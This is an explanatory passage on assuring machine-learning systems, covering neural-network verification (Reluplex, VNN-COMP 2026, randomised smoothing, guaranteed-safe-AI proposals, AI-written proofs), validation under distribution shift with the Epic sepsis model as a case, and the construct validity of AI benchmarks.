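Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It took five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and scored the five possible advisories, with the lowest score marking the best.

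Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree for a while and repairs the disagreements one by one. Only when it has repaired the same ReLU five times does it split on it. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds settled all the others. The results for seven of the ten properties were:

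| Property, condensed | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
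| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The last counterexample was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues planned to have it retrained. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless. They arose because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. The property was therefore wrong, and recognising this took human judgement even for a system with five inputs.

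Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the 41 proofs in the first row.

### How far the tools have come

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

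| Networks | Parameters | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifiers for small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |

Two other tools also solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit, and many of the winner's proofs took about two seconds. Hardware has also changed since 2017, so better algorithms do not account for all of the improvement.

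Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but its 18 problems involved only small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. The vision transformers, which belong to the same broad family of designs as modern language models, were roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winning tool left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result is hard to evaluate because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose an unsound verifier. The organizers penalized ACT for ten results on other benchmarks.

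Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One classifier of small photographs, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in every pixel value, correctly classified 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was correct and would stay correct under any such change. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, correctly classified only 57.2%, and α,β-CROWN found the corresponding proof for 35.5%.

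Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to back up a counterexample, and the winner had one such result. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another gives a valid counterexample, the counterexample shows that the proof is wrong, but if every tool wrongly reports a proof, comparing their results doesn't reveal the mistake. Some benchmarks therefore have known answers, including 100 networks that encode logic puzzles much as described above. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

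Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that tiny numerical changes to the input of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, would not alter its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). For one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. The researchers then raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 and found no wrong certificates, but the share of samples certified fell to 40%. Because they set the multiplier by trial and error, the certificates are strong evidence but not quite proofs.

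A useful property of a language model would have to cover many different texts, not tiny numerical changes to a single text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and check its outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every text. Verification becomes practical only if the set of texts has a compact description, such as a grammar, that a verifier can reason about as a whole.

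### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it treats the network as a black box instead of analysing its formula. An engineer adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer, which is the answer the certificate applies to.

Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a noisy copy gets the answer "crack" with probability $p$. If someone alters the photograph by a distance $d$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $d$. Most of the old cloud and the new one still overlap if $d$ is small, so the probability of "crack" cannot fall far. In the worst case it falls to $\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.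 "Crack" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means for every distance below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the engineer estimates it by sampling. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the network answers "crack" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. The engineer can then be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.61. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the size that VGG-16 takes, this radius covers a change of 0.61 to one value, or a change of less than half a brightness step to every value.

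The certificate is probabilistic because there is a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 that unlucky sampling made $p$ look too high. It also covers only the vote, not the original network, so the drone would have to run the network many times for each photograph. Some tools at VNN-COMP use a different sampling method, conformal prediction, on networks too large for exact analysis. Ladner and colleagues note that it too gives only probabilistic guarantees.

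### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a neural network takes the network's inputs as given. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, assume that the distance to the intruder is correct, so if a faulty sensor supplies the wrong distance, the advisory may be wrong for the actual encounter even though the proof holds. For networks that use camera images, realistic disturbances are hard to describe mathematically. One VNN-COMP benchmark involves a network that identifies indoor objects while the camera moves slightly, but it covers only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much smaller than those of a drone in the wind.

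Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. At VNN-COMP, a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine and not on another, because the two add the same numbers in a different order. The organizers fixed a reference machine and software version so that verdicts are repeatable, though they may not hold on other machines. Other researchers verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code with known answers for testing tools that do this.

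Katz and colleagues proved which advisory the networks give, but not that an aircraft following it avoids a collision. To prove that, engineers also need equations for how the aircraft moves and how the next advisory depends on its new position. Tools can do this for small systems. The VNN-COMP winner solved all 12 problems in a benchmark of control tasks with two to six variables, and all 80 in another that concerned a simplified quadrotor. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small neural network replaces the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only to the extent that this network accurately predicts how it moves.

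And no proof covers a requirement that nobody has managed to write down.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes including an AI system's surroundings in the proof. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

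Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical, and conclude that the standards for them should be at least as strict. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety.

The argument for proofs also depends on the premise that tests cannot justify high confidence in advanced AI. Without that premise, someone could accept the rest of the argument and still see no need for proofs, because existing standards rely heavily on tests. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance, for example, used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues give one reason to accept the premise, which is that a network may misbehave between tested points. This casts doubt on whether tests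 can show the complete absence of errors, but whether they can show that errors are rare enough is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how rare the errors must be.

The demand for a world model is probably the most contested part. Engineers can write equations for how two aircraft move, but nobody has equations for how a patient will act on a chatbot's advice. A defender can reply that the model only has to set limits on what could happen, not predict what will, and that operators can shut the system down if events go outside those limits. This works well for physical systems, but for people, limits wide enough to be correct may include outcomes so bad that no useful system would pass verification.

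Developers use machine learning when the behavior they want is hard to specify, and a safety specification is hard to write for the same reason. The proposal has a better answer here, because a safety specification can consist of prohibitions, such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose", and need not define good advice. Still, such a list covers only the harms its writers thought of, and the harmless counterexamples for ACAS Xu show that even experts working on a narrow problem can write the wrong rule.

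Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that systems with guarantees are feasible and could remain competitive with systems without them. The VNN-COMP results are evidence against this if the verifier has to analyse the network itself. The tools struggle with small transformers, and the classifier trained to tolerate larger changes got nearly a third fewer test images right. A natural alternative is to leave the large model unverified and have it produce something easier to check, such as a program or a plan, along with a proof that the result is safe. This approach depends heavily on how well AI systems can write proofs.

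### Proofs written by AI

Language models have become very good at writing formal proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs suit language models because a small, trustworthy program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so mistakes do little damage and the model can try again. In September 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

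A month later, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries, work that used to take experts years. The proofs build on the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof and adds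 that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs.

These guarantees hold only for a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and only for the parts of a library that the test programs call. The specification was unusually easy to get, since nearly every program should avoid crashing.

The results weaken the objection that the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal requires too much work on proofs, at least for ordinary code. An AI system that writes control software could now plausibly supply a proof with it. Producing the world model and the specification is still as hard as before, because the proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the stated property, not that the property is the right one.

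Success with the libraries may also not carry over to trained models. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason why it never runs past the end of the data, and that reason can be written out as a proof. There may be no comparably short reason why a trained network recognises a crack under every change in brightness, in which case a better proof writer would still face an enormous number of cases. AI can help build the tools that work through those cases. In two months, two researchers used Anthropic's programming agent to create Vibecheck, the verifier that placed second at VNN-COMP. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties.

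The practical gain for the bridge authority would be in the drone's conventional software. Claude might well prove that a corrupted image file can never crash the flight computer. But proving that the detector finds fatigue cracks would still require a mathematical definition of a fatigue crack in a photograph.

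## Validation: whether test results hold where the system is used

Nobody can prove that the drone's detector finds fatigue cracks, so the bridge authority has to judge it by its results on a sample of photographs. Those results are useful only if they also hold on the authority's own bridges. Statistical theory guarantees this when the sample is drawn at random from the same population as the photographs the detector will be used on, but real deployments often break that condition.

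### The guarantee from held-out data

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning turns on "one simple trick", which is to split the data and keep one part back for testing. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of the cases that a model $f$ will meet, meaning how often each kind of case occurs. Each case has an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The error rate that users will experience is

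$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)\neq y]$$

Engineers cannot measure this directly, because most of the cases lie in the future. Instead they measure the share of errors $L_S(f)$ on a test set $S$ of $n$ cases. Suppose these cases are independent random draws from $\mathcal{D}$, and nobody used them to build or choose the model. Then in about 95% of such tests, the two error rates differ by no more than roughly

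$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{L_S(f)\,(1-L_S(f))}{n}}$$

The drone missed 4% of 1,000 cracks, which gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. For a test set of 10,000 images the margin is at most one point, according to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

This guarantee holds even if nobody can define a crack in pixels or explain how the detector works. But it covers only the average error rate on cases from the same distribution as the test set, not the rate for any particular kind of crack.

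A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a racing drone, controlled by a learned model, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily beat it on a slightly different track.

No theorem can cover every possible shift. The crack detector missed 40 cracks in its test, and on a bridge where all the cracks resembled those 40, it might find none. To predict performance after a shift, engineers need to know how the new cases differ from those in the test.

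### When only the base rate changes

One simple kind of shift is a change in how common a condition is. Suppose an alarm for a disease goes off for 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and stays off for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The developer tests the alarm in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. A second hospital, where 2% have it, then buys the alarm.

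| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% |
| Share of patients classified correctly | 89% | 90% |

The alarm is the same in both places, and its overall accuracy is even slightly higher in the second hospital. Yet a nurse there will find about six false alarms for every true one. If $p$ is the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are true is

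$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The second hospital could have worked this out before buying the alarm if the sensitivity and specificity were the same at both hospitals. They often differ, because a hospital with fewer ill patients usually has patients who are different in other ways too.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. The US company Epic Systems sells hospital-records software that includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient's risk and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals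 adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external check of the sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 hospitalizations at their own institution. They used a definition of sepsis close to that of US health agencies and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

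Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), catching 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missing 1,709. An alarm that went off at random for 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the cases. Only 12% of the model's alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, and an alert could have helped those patients most.

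Singh gave two reasons for the gap between the figures. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize and when. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis less useful for patients.

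A later study of 77,000 patients at the same institution shows how much the timing of predictions matters. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the AUC was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model therefore did well mainly once doctors already suspected sepsis. Since 87% is above the range Epic had reported, unusual patients at Michigan are unlikely to explain most of the 2021 result.

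Epic replied that the 2021 study had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study addresses a different question from predictive accuracy, because the effect on deaths also depends on how staff respond to alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external checks of the original model found AUCs from 47% to 83%.

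In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital system's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

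| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate among encounters without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site; the old one's AUC on the same patients ranged from 65% to 84%. Epic's own AUCs for the new version, 83% to 86%, were close to the external ones. The new version's AUC fell by just one to three points when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the revision seems to have largely fixed the original fault.

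Base rates don't fully explain the differences between sites. If MetroHealth had had Michigan's false-alarm rate, only about 6% of its alerts would have been true, instead of 20%. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it during a long and complicated stay. The thresholds also differ, so a hospital that copied another's could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

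These results may still overstate the model's accuracy. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by the end of that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also required that clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could appear correct because it had prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the launch, which is somewhat reassuring. In August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the original version.

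### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

Hospital systems that each train their own copy get different models, and a good test score leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developers get then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random steps in training.

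Suppose one crack detector has learned to rely on thin dark lines, and another on the rust that usually surrounds a cracked weld. If all the cracked welds in the test photographs are rusty, both detectors may score 96%, but the second would fail on a freshly painted bridge.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores gave little indication of which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

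The same pattern appeared in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Their results varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

Other failures under distribution shift affect all models trained on the same data. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots, and the marks helped to predict the diagnosis. Any model trained for the best possible score would tend to use them and would do worse on unmarked skin. With underspecification, a model that scores just as well and also works after the shift may exist, but the training procedure does not favor it.

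The size of the effect depends on the type of shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracy of the 50 classifiers had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The large spread came from severe artificial damage to the images, which many systems will never encounter.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure performance separately for different groups, on deliberately shifted data, or before and after a particular change to an input. For instance, the bridge authority could photograph some freshly painted welds. But *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model may do well on shifted data by accident. Stress tests also depend on their designers guessing correctly what will change.

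### The ImageNet re-test

In 2019 Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new data that were as similar as possible to the original data. They repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had been a standard benchmark for almost a decade. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave workers the same labelling instructions, and ran the models on 10,000 new images.

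Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on a new test set than on the original, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. The remaining explanation, after chance and overfitting were ruled out, was that the new images were slightly harder. The drop was too large to be due to chance. Developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original images, but if this had caused the drop through overfitting, newer models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older ones, and each point gained on the original test set corresponded to an average of 1.1 points on the new one.

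*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the new test set's difficulty to the matching procedure. The replication had matched images by how many workers agreed with the label. With few workers per image, some ambiguous photographs get high agreement by luck, so the new set contained more of them than the agreement rates suggested. Correcting for this bias explained all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy, which means that about eight points came from a difference the replication's researchers had carefully tried to remove.

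The ranking of the models barely changed. The best model on the old images came third on the new ones, and most others moved by only a few places. Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that accuracy also drops a lot on later alternatives to ImageNet, while the order remains stable. This stability helps researchers who use benchmarks to choose between methods. But a hospital or a bridge authority also needs to know whether the best model is good enough, which a ranking can't show.

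### Models with no single intended use

Unlike the sepsis model, which has a stated purpose, a general-purpose language model may draft contracts in one office and answer medical questions in another, and its developer cannot list all its uses. Since validation means checking a system against its intended use, nobody can validate such a model as a whole. Developers instead publish scores on benchmarks in many subjects, and buyers infer that the model will also do well at their own tasks.

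The best argument for inferring success on unknown tasks from success on known ones is that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. If one general ability explains this pattern, results on known tasks are evidence about unknown ones. Ilić and Gignac, cited in Reynolds (2026), *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, found a strong common factor across 591 models and 12 tests. But the pattern may not last. In Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, which Reynolds also cites, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023–2024 and 64% after reasoning models arrived.

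Test rankings do not always hold in use either. Jung and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires designed for humans. For sexism and racism, this ranking ran opposite to the ranking based on the models' behaviour in realistic tasks.

Reynolds asks when a result is "projectible", meaning that there is good reason to extend it to unobserved cases. For example, a high score on legal questions fits the hypothesis that a model reasons well about law, but it fits the narrower hypothesis that the model answers legal questions well when given the relevant texts equally well. The predictions of the two hypotheses differ only when the model has to find the texts itself, so testing it on more questions that come with the texts won't show which hypothesis is right.

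A buyer's reasoning usually has several steps, such as from the benchmark to draft documents and from the drafts to documents that a lawyer has reviewed. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step is not enough. The steps must also meet, which requires a match in five respects:

- the object, such as a bare model or a product with a search tool and a human reviewer
- the population of cases, with a rule for which ones count
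- the conditions, including instructions, settings and databases
- the outcome, such as correct answers or defects in a finished document
- the period, including the version of the system

If two steps differ in one of these, someone has to provide evidence that the difference does no harm. Reynolds points to legal-research products that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because they searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in more than 17% of the answers from two of them. The vendors had treated a property of one component, the trusted database, as evidence about the output of the whole product.

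Even steps that match can give a wrong answer together. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the presence of a defect in a draft, and $Z$ the presence of a defect after review. Then

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_{d}P(Z\mid D=d,\,B)\;P(D=d\mid B)$$

A study of reviewers usually measures $P(Z\mid D)$ averaged over systems, but the formula needs the probability for systems with a particular score. Suppose a low-scoring system produces 80 defective drafts and a high-scoring one produces 20. The low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 78 of its 80 defective drafts. The high-scoring system mostly omits relevant cases, and reviewers catch only 12 of its 20. They therefore miss eight defective drafts from the high-scoring system and two from the low-scoring one. A buyer who applied the reviewers' overall catch rate of 90% to the high-scoring system would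 expect them to miss only two.

Reynolds proposes testing the complete procedure on the buyer's own cases. In the paper's made-up example, a law firm in Ontario will accept defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. In 200 requests about termination clauses, one memo is still defective after review, and the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.4%. In 200 requests about notice periods, 18 are still defective, so the firm should not use the system for those. A local study like this replaces the benchmark result as evidence for deciding whether to use the system. It doesn't confirm the benchmark, because a test of one system cannot show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. The benchmark can still help the firm decide which systems to try.

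Developers have a role here too, because averages can hide what a buyer needs to know. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's average score typically changed by 0.7 points, but scores on individual questions rose or fell by about 7 points. Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep results for individual questions and make them available for checking.

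Reynolds admits that the method can be expensive, that evaluators may overlook an important difference, and that nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. A firm can also narrow a failed claim until it passes. The larger difficulty is probably that general-purpose models have too many uses to study each one locally. A law firm can sample 400 of its own requests, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no local study to consult. For much everyday use of these models, benchmark scores and the developer's broader tests may be the only evidence available.

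### Local validation in medicine

Medical researchers already recommend something close to Reynolds's approach. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them locally, and advise each health system to validate them on its own patients. A study at several sites shows how widely performance varies, but a hospital outside the study still has to find out where in that range its own performance falls.

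*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent test at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The hospitals trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024 they ran it on another 198,494 encounters, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Alerts therefore could not influence treatment, so the predictions could not make themselves come true.

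The AUC was 89% under the definition of sepsis used in training, 94% under the one for hospital quality reports, and 85% under the one for public-health surveillance. For predictions over the next eight hours, it also varied by where patients were treated, from 90% in the emergency department to 82% on ordinary wards and 76% in intensive care. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including so many low-risk patients raises the overall AUC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC over the whole stay was 75%.

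At one possible threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. The hospitals had these figures before any clinician saw an alert, so they could decide whether that many false alarms were acceptable. The figures apply only to the version tested and might not hold if the model were later changed.

Smaller hospitals will find this harder. The two smallest in the group together recorded 11,215 encounters in more than five months, with 102 cases of sepsis under one definition and 19 under another. With 19 cases, missing one more changes the measured sensitivity by about five percentage points. A small hospital may have to rely on results from larger ones, and it would then need evidence that its patients are similar enough to theirs.

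## Measurement validity: whether a benchmark measures what it names

The sepsis model's measured accuracy at Mass General Brigham depended on the definition of sepsis, even though doctors diagnose sepsis every day. Language model developers publish scores for "reasoning", "safety" and "software engineering", and people agree much less about what those words mean. Someone has to establish what such a score measures before a buyer can ask whether it will apply in a new setting.

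Whether a benchmark measures what it names is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark's score is evidence for claims about the quality it names. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that the question arises whenever a test is supposed to measure a quality that is not "operationally defined" (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft, 2026). For example, people can disagree about whether a set of programming problems measures software engineering.

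### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should learn from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed concepts such as democracy. They divide measurement into four levels. For the claim "this model can do software engineering", the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Working out what users need; designing, writing, reviewing and maintaining software |
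| Systematized concept: an explicit definition | Fixing reported faults in existing Python programs without breaking anything else |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure that produces the scores | 500 old fault reports, each with automated tests that a fix must pass |
| Measurement: the result | The model passes on 80% |

The definition in the second row covers only a small part of the concept in the first. A model could score 80% and still be unable to design a program from scratch. The narrow definition does no harm if people read the score as a measure of fixing Python faults, but many will read it as a measure of software engineering. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. The definition is then implicit in the data and scoring code, where people outside the field can hardly dispute it. For example,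 two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping gave crowdworkers only a general definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

A benchmark can also fail to measure what it was defined to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks about airline bookings. An agent can pass this way whenever the correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged.

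The score also depends on how people run the test. A language model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on how it runs this popular coding benchmark, reports a major upgrade to the scaffold and token limits in February 2026. Key models scored significantly higher when Epoch re-tested them, so part of each score reflects the set-up and not the model.

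Wallach and colleagues recommend several checks on benchmark scores. Scores on a software engineering benchmark, for example, should agree with other trusted measures of the same skill (convergent validity). They should not track something unrelated, such as how much public code a model has memorized (discriminant validity). They should also predict something outside the benchmark, such as whether software projects accept the model's fixes (predictive validity). Some mathematics benchmarks have failed the discriminant check because models' scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

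### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark developers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and used a keyword search to reduce these to 2,189. A language model screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

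| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a fixed answer | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

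Almost half of the definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that experts widely accept. About one in eight benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of using such data with a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

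Many benchmarks also test skills they do not name. About a fifth require answers in a structured format, and a model that reasons well can lose marks for a misplaced bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately, so that evaluators can tell formatting errors from reasoning errors.

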